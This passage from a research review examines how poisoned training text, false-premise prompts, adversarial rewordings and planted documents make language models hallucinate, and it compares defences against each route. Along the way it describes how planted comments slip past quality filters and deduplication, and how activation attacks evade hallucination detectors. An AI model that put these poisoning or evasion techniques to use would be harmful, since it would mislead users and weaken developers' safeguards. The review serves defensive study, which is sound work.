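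The error rate also counts every wrong answer, not only the planted one. Narrow fine-tuning can make a model forget things, and it may forget rare facts first. The study's main comparisons are between the altered texts and texts with other kinds of errors. A matched control trained on the true versions would show how much of the 18.7-point gap comes from the falsehoods.

### Easy to displace, hard to replace

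Peng and colleagues propose redundancy as the explanation. Repeated exposure may store a common fact in several sets of weights, so that some copies survive an attack. If so, models with fewer parameters should be more vulnerable, and they were. For popular topics, the rise in errors was 37.2% larger in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than in those with 70 or 72 billion, and for obscure topics it was 63.6% larger. Pruned and distilled models, which developers have made smaller to save computing power, also did worse than the originals. These results fit redundancy, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which large models start with wider gaps between true and false answers.

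Attacks on popular topics raised errors on related topics more than attacks on obscure topics did. When poisoning raised errors about Nvidia by about 42 percentage points, errors about its competitor AMD rose by about 15. Attacks on obscure topics raised errors by about 65 points on the target but by less than 7.5 on related topics. An attacker may therefore need more text to displace a popular fact, but doing so may affect more answers.

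Making a model lose a rare fact is also different from making it learn a particular replacement. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues tested methods that update a model's knowledge by changing its weights. Even after editing, models did worse on rare biomedical facts than on frequent ones. If this also holds for false updates, rare facts could be easy to remove but hard to replace with a chosen falsehood. Testing this requires counting planted answers separately from other errors.

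### What prompt attacks add

Some prompt experiments suggest that thin training coverage makes a model easier to mislead, although they did not measure how often the material appeared in training data. For example, models accepted familiar health myths far less often than false advice that physicians had just made up, but coverage is only one possible reason for that gap.

Invented terms are an extreme case of thin coverage, because they almost never appear in training data. Questions about them have no true answer, so they can't be used to test whether an attack makes a model abandon a fact it learned. A better test would be to add the same kind of false premise to real questions and count how often each answer is stated in the training corpus.

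Zhang and colleagues' method for searching a 1.3-trillion-token corpus could roughly estimate those counts. In tests without any attack, they found that questions made of more frequent phrases were slightly less likely to produce hallucinations. The AUROC was about 0.6. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction.

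Answers consisting of very frequent phrases were also often hallucinations, which supports the idea that common answers can crowd out rare ones. A test of whether training frequency affects vulnerability to prompt attacks would therefore need to count how often both the true and false answers appear in the training data. Otherwise, a very common false answer could make an ordinary fact look unusually vulnerable.

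### Features that mark a name as known

Whether a model guesses or abstains seems to depend partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this recognition inside Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

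The researchers tested athletes, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mainly on known names, such as the song "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on unknown ones, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated the two groups were in the model's middle layers.

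The researchers then changed the model's internal state x by adding a feature's direction d:

new state = x + αd,

where α sets the strength. On 100 questions about unknown names, boosting the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B abstain almost every time. Preventing the model from using that feature greatly reduced abstentions. Boosting the "known" feature reduced them only slightly, though in one case it made the model invent details about a non-existent basketball player, Wilson Brown, after it had originally declined to answer.

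These features affect behaviour, but the interventions were very strong, with the added direction about twice as large as the model's normal internal state. The effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions show what the features can do when researchers force them, but not how much the features vary between ordinary questions.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the model before fine-tuning, and the same features controlled abstention in the chat version. Pretraining apparently creates the ability to recognise names, and fine-tuning connects it to abstention. This matters for thin coverage because a familiar name can come with unfamiliar facts. A corpus may mention a politician thousands of times but give the politician's birthday only once. That birthday would count towards the singleton rate, but the politician's name might still activate the "known"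 feature and make the model less likely to abstain. Such facts could be easier targets than facts about people the model has never encountered.

### Neurons linked to guessing and compliance

Another line of research links hallucination to a model's tendency to go along with a prompt. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons, the small computing units in a model's layers, that distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered falsely. For each neuron j, they measured its share of its layer's output while the model was writing the answer:

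contribution = size of neuron j's output / size of the layer's total output.

A simple classifier then selected the neurons that best predicted a false answer. These "H-Neurons" made up less than 0.1% of all neurons. On new trivia answers, half of them false, they identified hallucinations with 70–84% accuracy in six models, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also worked on questions about invented things in five of the models, but in Llama-3.1-8B their accuracy was 43%, worse than guessing.

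Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons affect behaviour by multiplying their activity by a factor between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", of which hallucination is one form.

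Two later studies also switched the neurons off but measured question answering instead of compliance. In the table, the effect in *H-Neurons* is assumed to be in percentage points for each increase of 1 in the factor.

| Study | Change to the neurons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Multiplied by 0 to 3 | Compliance up by 3.0 points (smaller models) or 2.4 (larger models) |
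| Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* | Switched off | Hallucination rate up by 0.2 points, not significant |
| Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Switched off | Accuracy down by 2.4 points on trivia and 0.9 on biomedical questions |

Switching the neurons off made answers less accurate, when it should have made them more accurate if the neurons caused hallucinations. Cavus and colleagues treat the result as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, since switching off random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce it. One possible reason for the drop in accuracy is that they scored abstentions as incorrect. A less compliant model might say "I don't know" more often, which would lower its accuracy and could also reduce its hallucinations.

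The neurons may also be only one of many sets that carry the same signal. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons that the classifier had left out. If many other neurons carry the same signal, switching off a few would change little, which is what Vaddi and Vaddi found.

The signal also depended on the subject. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 when tested in the domain they were trained on, and 0.56 when tested in other domains. But the domains included judging the tone of financial news and spotting insecure code, where a wrong answer is not necessarily a hallucination, so part of the drop may come from mixing different kinds of mistakes.

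Changing one small set of neurons moved four kinds of compliance in the same general direction, which is some evidence of a shared cause. A broad tendency to produce an answer could explain this without a specific mechanism for falsehoods. One of the four tests, which used FaithEval, also complicates the link to hallucination. It counted following a false document as over-compliance, whereas Sharma and colleagues counted departing from the same kind of document as unfaithful. Reducing compliance could therefore prevent factual errors but cause unfaithful answers.

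Gao and colleagues traced the neurons to pretraining by applying the classifiers to the models as they were before fine-tuning. The classifiers still predicted false answers better than chance, and fine-tuning had generally changed these neurons less than others. The experiment did not vary how often a fact appeared in the training data, so it doesn't establish that gaps in that data create the link between these neurons and false answers.

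### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would control both the training data and the attacks. Researchers could start with an open corpus of 100 billion tokens and invent 1,000 people, each with a birthplace. For 100 of them, the corpus would never give the birthplace. The others would form nine groups of 100, one for each combination of these settings:

- The birthplace appears in 10, 100 or 1,000 documents.
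- None, 10% or 30% of those documents give the wrong place.

At 300 tokens each, the planted documents would total about 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the corpus. They should vary in wording, so that the experiment tests coverage rather than exact repetition. Half the people in every group should also appear in many other documents that don't mention a birthplace. This would separate the effect of a familiar name from the effect of a well-covered fact.

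Every group would then face the same false premises, rewordings and planted documents. The model should get as many tries at the unaltered questions as at the attacked ones, and correct answers, planted falsehoods, other falsehoods and abstentions should be counted separately. Recording the "known" features and H-Neurons during the attacks would show whether these signals differ between rare and common facts and whether they predict which attacks succeed.

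Testing poisoning would require two more sets of training runs. In the first, each person would get 50 new documents with a false birthplace, regardless of existing coverage. These would outnumber the original documents five to one for the birthplaces with the fewest documents, but make up less than 5% of the total for those with the most. In the second, each person would get as many false documents as there are originals. Matched controls would train on the same new documents with the true birthplace.

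If rare facts were more vulnerable than common ones only at the first dose, the explanation would be that common facts have more true documents to outnumber the false ones. If rare facts were more vulnerable at both doses, the reason would probably be that the model stores them less securely. If common facts were more vulnerable at both doses, the result would contradict the hypothesis.

Four existing studies each cover part of this design, but none combines controlled training frequencies with an attack. Miao and Kearns controlled how often models saw invented biographies, but they studied hallucination without an attacker. Churina and colleagues varied the share of false passages, but used facts that existing models had already learned to an unknown degree. Peng and colleagues compared popular and obscure topics without controlling their training frequency. Tian and Rizoiu used matched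 controls but tested well-known capitals. A first step requiring little compute would be to train small models on invented biographies, as Miao and Kearns did, and give them the same false premises about rare and common facts.

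## Which defences still work under attack

Most defences against hallucination look for a warning sign, such as clumsy writing, repeated text or a model's own uncertainty. An attacker can try to produce falsehoods without that sign, so a defence that catches ordinary errors may miss deliberate ones. Researchers need to test each defence with and without an attack.

### Cleaning the training data

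Quality filters score text mainly on how it is written. A developer typically trains a classifier to recognise pages that resemble Wikipedia or educational material, then discards pages that score too low. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Beijing is the capital of Spain" have almost the same style, so they should get almost the same score. The classifier also scores whole pages, so a bad comment can pass the filter if it appears below a good article. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, a page with a planted comment denying that gravity exists in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

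Wu (2026) notes in *Data Optimization for LLMs* that nearly all studies use "data quality" to mean correctness or cleanness. The gravity comment was clean but incorrect, so filtering for one property does not replace filtering for the other.

Deduplication removes near-identical passages, which according to Wu make up 3–14% of the tokens in collections such as Common Crawl. It should stop an attacker who posts the same paragraph thousands of times. But in tests by Graf and colleagues, it made no difference to how many planted comments survived, and an attacker can have a language model word every copy differently.

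Rewriting the text with another model works better against triggers than against false claims. In documents that paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the trigger survived rewriting in 6.7% of cases. The harmful content survived in 70.0%, roughly as often as the false product comparisons did. Graf and colleagues did not train models on the rewritten text, so the effect on models' answers is unknown.

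They also proposed provenance checks but did not test them. A developer could remove readers' comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive copies of a page to find new text. Removing comments would block this route but would also discard genuine ones. It would not stop an attacker who runs the website, as the Pravda network does.

Checking facts addresses the problem directly, but the knowledge-graph screen for medical text raised too many false alarms to work as an automatic filter. Language models can also check facts, but cautious phrasing can mislead them. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V2 changed their verdict from false to not false in 25% of cases after researchers reworded false claims about climate to express uncertainty. Some of those changes may be correct, since "some people suspect that X" can be true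 when X is false. But a model trained on many such sentences might still learn to repeat X.

Adding clean text is not a dependable remedy either, because it can strengthen poison that has a trigger.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can fine-tune a model to say "I don't know" about facts it lacks, or score wrong answers lower than abstentions. Kalai and colleagues want the most influential existing benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding more hallucination tests would not remove the incentive to guess.

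When there is no attacker, training a model to abstain can prevent many errors. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, it removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and few of the correct ones. However, models trained to reject illogical requests about drugs also refused some valid ones.

An attacker can exploit this caution. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is at least 75%, and rewording the question lowers its confidence in a correct answer from 80% to 70%. The model will withhold that answer even though it still assigns every alternative a lower probability, so the user loses information without being told anything false.

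Sharma and colleagues found rewordings that made models reply "Unable to answer" to questions whose answers were in the models' documents. They did not compare models with and without abstention training, so their results do not show how much the training adds to this weakness.

Misleading patterns in the training data can also stop a model from abstaining when it should. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and linked their surnames to attributes such as birth city, varying the probability ρ that a surname determined the attribute. They pretrained small models on some of these people, then fine-tuned the models to say "I don't know" when asked about people who were not in the pretraining data.

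As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about people who weren't in their training data and recalled fewer facts about people who were. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. The models apparently guessed from the surname. The experiment involved no attacker, but someone could plant false biographies that create the same kind of surname pattern.

### When a model is consistently wrong

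Some detectors ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. The best-known measure is semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all the answers agree, the entropy is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is about 0.69.

The formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. If a model gives the right date for a battle 95% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, its entropy is about 0.20. If poisoning reverses those shares, the entropy is still 0.20. This detector would be most likely to flag poisoning that left the model giving the right and wrong dates about equally often.

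Even without an attacker, a model's uncertainty only roughly indicates whether its answer is wrong. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) reports that the entropy of word choice averaged 0.36 for wrong answers and 0.29 for correct ones, with substantial overlap. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of 0.58. That is barely better than chance, and classifiers that use the model's internal states scored 0.77 to 0.92. The test used only five answers per question, and more might have helped. Still, the result is relevant to poisoning, because training text repeats common misconceptions much as it repeats poisoned claims.

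Reading internal states is only a partial defence. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, classifiers that read these states also became less accurate as the link between surnames and attributes grew stronger. They then tested existing models on factual questions, grouped by how often the subjects of the question and of the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

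The tests of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 measured only confidence and consistency, both of which rose with the strength of the association. Some of that confidence may have been justified, because strongly associated answers may be right more often.

A misleading prompt can also make a model give wrong answers with low uncertainty. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, had a language model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to include plausible errors. They then sampled 15 answers per question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. With the false passages, the models often got the same question wrong every time. When their answers to a question went from mostly right to mostly wrong, their uncertainty stayed low. A classifier based on the models' internal states detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did.

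*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) seems to contradict this, because it reports that Llama 2's entropy rose from 0.39 to 0.90 on one dataset when each question came with a passage about something else. But those passages offered no clear answer. An attacker would write a passage that states a specific falsehood, which gives the model's responses an answer to agree on.

Models can also be confidently wrong about facts they know, even when the prompt contains no misleading passage. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found such errors in every model they tested, using ordinary prompts. Methods that reduced hallucinations on average did disproportionately badly on these cases. A classifier trained to catch them did 1–5% better than the general methods.

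An attacker who controls the running model can evade a detector more directly. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) changed a model's activations to push it towards hallucination, while less than 10% of the added signal was visible to the detector. Combining several signals may make evasion harder. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined entropy with two other kinds of measure. In the best cases, accuracy rose by 64.92% under attack and 43.34% without one, so typical gains were smaller.

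### Five defences against indirect wording

*The Illusionist's Prompt* provides the broadest comparison of defences against a hallucination attack. GPT-4o rewrites each question to make it harder to read, less formal and less concrete, with instructions to preserve its meaning. The attack needs no access to the target model's weights or probabilities. The researchers tested five defences:

- TruthX shifts a model's internal state in a direction associated with truthful answers.
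- ICD trains a copy of the model to hallucinate, then makes the original less likely to choose words that the copy favours.
- Multi-agent debate has several models discuss their answers over several rounds until they agree.
- HonestLLM adds a prompt that tells the model to look for confusing or unanswerable parts of the question first.
- FreshPrompt adds results from a Google search.

GPT-4o scored the answers to TruthfulQA questions from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more hallucination. These scores are not error rates. Each cell gives the score for the original questions, then the score for the rewritten ones.

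| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-1.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 → 6.09 | 4.23 → 5.52 | 2.94 → 4.78 | 2.45 → 4.13 |
| TruthX | 3.35 → 4.17 | 4.08 → 4.88 | Needs weights | Needs weights |
| ICD | 3.20 → 4.59 | 3.82 → 5.86 | Needs weights | Needs weights |
| Debate | 3.99 → 6.00 | 4.79 → 5.86 | 2.83 → 4.46 | 2.47 → 3.38 |
| HonestLLM | 3.02 → 3.95 | 2.91 → 4.13 | 1.84 → 3.36 | 2.16 → 3.31 |
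| FreshPrompt | 4.17 → 5.78 | 4.45 → 5.50 | 2.92 → 4.80 | 2.00 → 3.40 |

The attack raised the score in every case, but HonestLLM helped more than the paper's conclusion that the defences failed suggests. It lowered the scores of all four attacked models by 0.8 to 2.1 points compared with no defence. Llama 2 and Vicuna scored about the same with both the attack and HonestLLM as they did with neither. This fits the large effect of a one-line warning in the tests with invented medical details.

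Search results made almost no difference to GPT-4o or Vicuna under attack, perhaps because an obscure question also makes a poor search query. Vicuna scored higher with either debate or ICD than with no defence. Small differences in the table mean little, because the defended and undefended tests did not always use the same setting for selecting output words. Changing only that setting moved Gemini's score under attack from 4.13 to 3.68.

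Some of HonestLLM's benefit may come from abstention. The judge also gave each answer a second score, with instructions to raise it for refusals and indirect answers. On the original questions, HonestLLM raised that score from about 3.4 to more than 4.8 for both open models. GPT-4o's score barely changed, so its benefit probably came from making fewer false statements.

The attack's scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because rewriting often changed the questions' meaning. The rewritten questions had an average similarity to the originals of only 0.66, on a scale where identical questions score 1 and unrelated ones 0.07. In one published example, a question about what the best medicine is became one about whether the most effective remedy is still undiscovered. Most of the effect came from making questions less concrete, which alone gave an average score of 6.25, close to the 6.65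 for all the changes together. This involves replacing specific words with vaguer ones or metaphors, which can also easily change the meaning.

Human experts scored a sample of answers and found increases of 2.0 points for GPT-4o and 2.1 for Llama 2, compared with more than three points in the judge model's scores. The rewritten questions also led models to choose more wrong answers on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In a preliminary test of written answers, people judged GPT-4o wrong on 8% of the original questions, 17% of the less formal versions, 25% of the less readable ones and 33% of the less concrete ones. These rates match 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 12, so the test may have covered only 12 questions. Neither test included the five defences.

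The researchers also tried a filter that blocks prompts with unusually unpredictable text. It stopped every nonsense prompt from Yao and colleagues' earlier attack but none of the rewritten questions. Like the quality filters for training data, it detects odd writing but misses fluent text.

### Training on difficult rewordings

Developers can also train a model on rewordings that cause errors. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to reword questions, rewarding it for keeping the meaning and varying the wording, and later for making another model answer falsely. The rewordings also worked on GPT-5, a stronger model. A single rewording made GPT-5 fail on 6–10% of the questions it had answered correctly. With five rewordings per question, at least one made it fail on 15–26%.

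The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such rewordings, paired with the correct answers. All the training questions came from the SimpleQuestions dataset. For testing, four models each reworded every question up to eight times. The table shows results before and after fine-tuning, including on PopQA, a second dataset not used in training.

| Model that reworded the test questions | SimpleQuestions: every wording right | SimpleQuestions: at least one right | PopQA: every wording right | PopQA: at least one right |
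|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% | 6.1% → 10.6% | 26.5% → 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% | 7.9% → 11.1% | 26.2% → 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% | 9.2% → 12.9% | 24.5% → 23.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model much more consistent, even on rewordings by models that had not supplied its training data. In the first row, among SimpleQuestions items the model answered correctly in at least one wording, the share it answered correctly in every wording rose from 16% to 48%. Fewer questions had at least one correct answer after fine-tuning. This does not necessarily mean that the model lost knowledge, because a model that guesses inconsistently has more chances to be right once.

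Training on the original questions might have produced some of the same gain, but the comparison has no such control. The published results also omit accuracy on the original wording, so any loss of accuracy in ordinary use is unknown. Most of the training answers were probably new to the model, and training on such answers increased false answers in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. The scoring could hide a similar increase here because it counts both "unknown" and false answers as wrong.

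In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to restate each question, reword it and check that their answer stayed the same. Ordinary accuracy rose in five of six comparisons, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on maths fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Its answers still became more consistent, with the average spread in its accuracy across three wordings of a maths question falling from about 0.26 to 0.20. The same two models wrote the rewordings for both training and testing, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit extends to unfamiliar attacks.

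Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, avoid written rewordings altogether. Their method adds a shift δ to the model's internal representation of a question and solves

maximise the size of δ, provided that the model's prediction loss changes by no more than ε.

The limit is meant to preserve the question's meaning. The model then trains to give the right response despite the shift. When tested on the worst of several wordings of a question, its responses win against GPT-4's more often than they do after ordinary fine-tuning, by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. This win rate measures general response quality, so the effect on hallucination is unknown.

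None of the three studies ran a new search for damaging wordings against the model after training it, which a real attacker would do. Liang and colleagues offer their search method, SECA, as a tool for reducing hallucinations, but do not list testing a defence among their next steps.

### Defences by attack route

The table includes results from the earlier experiments on poisoning, prompts and planted documents. "No test" means none of these studies tested the combination, and "n/a" means the defence does not act on that route.

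| Defence | False text in training | False claims in prompts | Reworded questions | Planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for style or fluency | Passed a fluent falsehood | No test | Stopped nonsense, passed fluent rewordings | No test |
| Deduplication | Did not change survival of planted comments | n/a | n/a | No test |
| Rewriting by another model | Kept 65% of false comparisons | n/a | No test | No test |
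| Provenance checks | No test | n/a | n/a | No test |
| Knowledge-graph screening | Caught 92% of harmful medical passages, with many false alarms | No test | No test | No test |
| Cautionary prompts | No significant benefit in small medical models | Large benefit for GPT-5 | Lower hallucination scores in all four models | No test |
| Training to abstain or refuse | Weakened by misleading patterns, no attacker | Rejected illogical requests, but also some valid ones | No test | No test |
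| Uncertainty or agreement between answers | Weak on common misconceptions, no attacker | No test | Blocked about half of altered or nonsense prompts | Uncertainty stayed low with false passages |
| Classifiers reading internal states | Weakened by misleading patterns, no attacker | No test | No test | Better than uncertainty scores with false passages |
| Training on rewordings | n/a | No test | More consistent answers, no new search against the trained model | No test |
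| Reranking | n/a | n/a | n/a | Made attacks harder, did not stop them |
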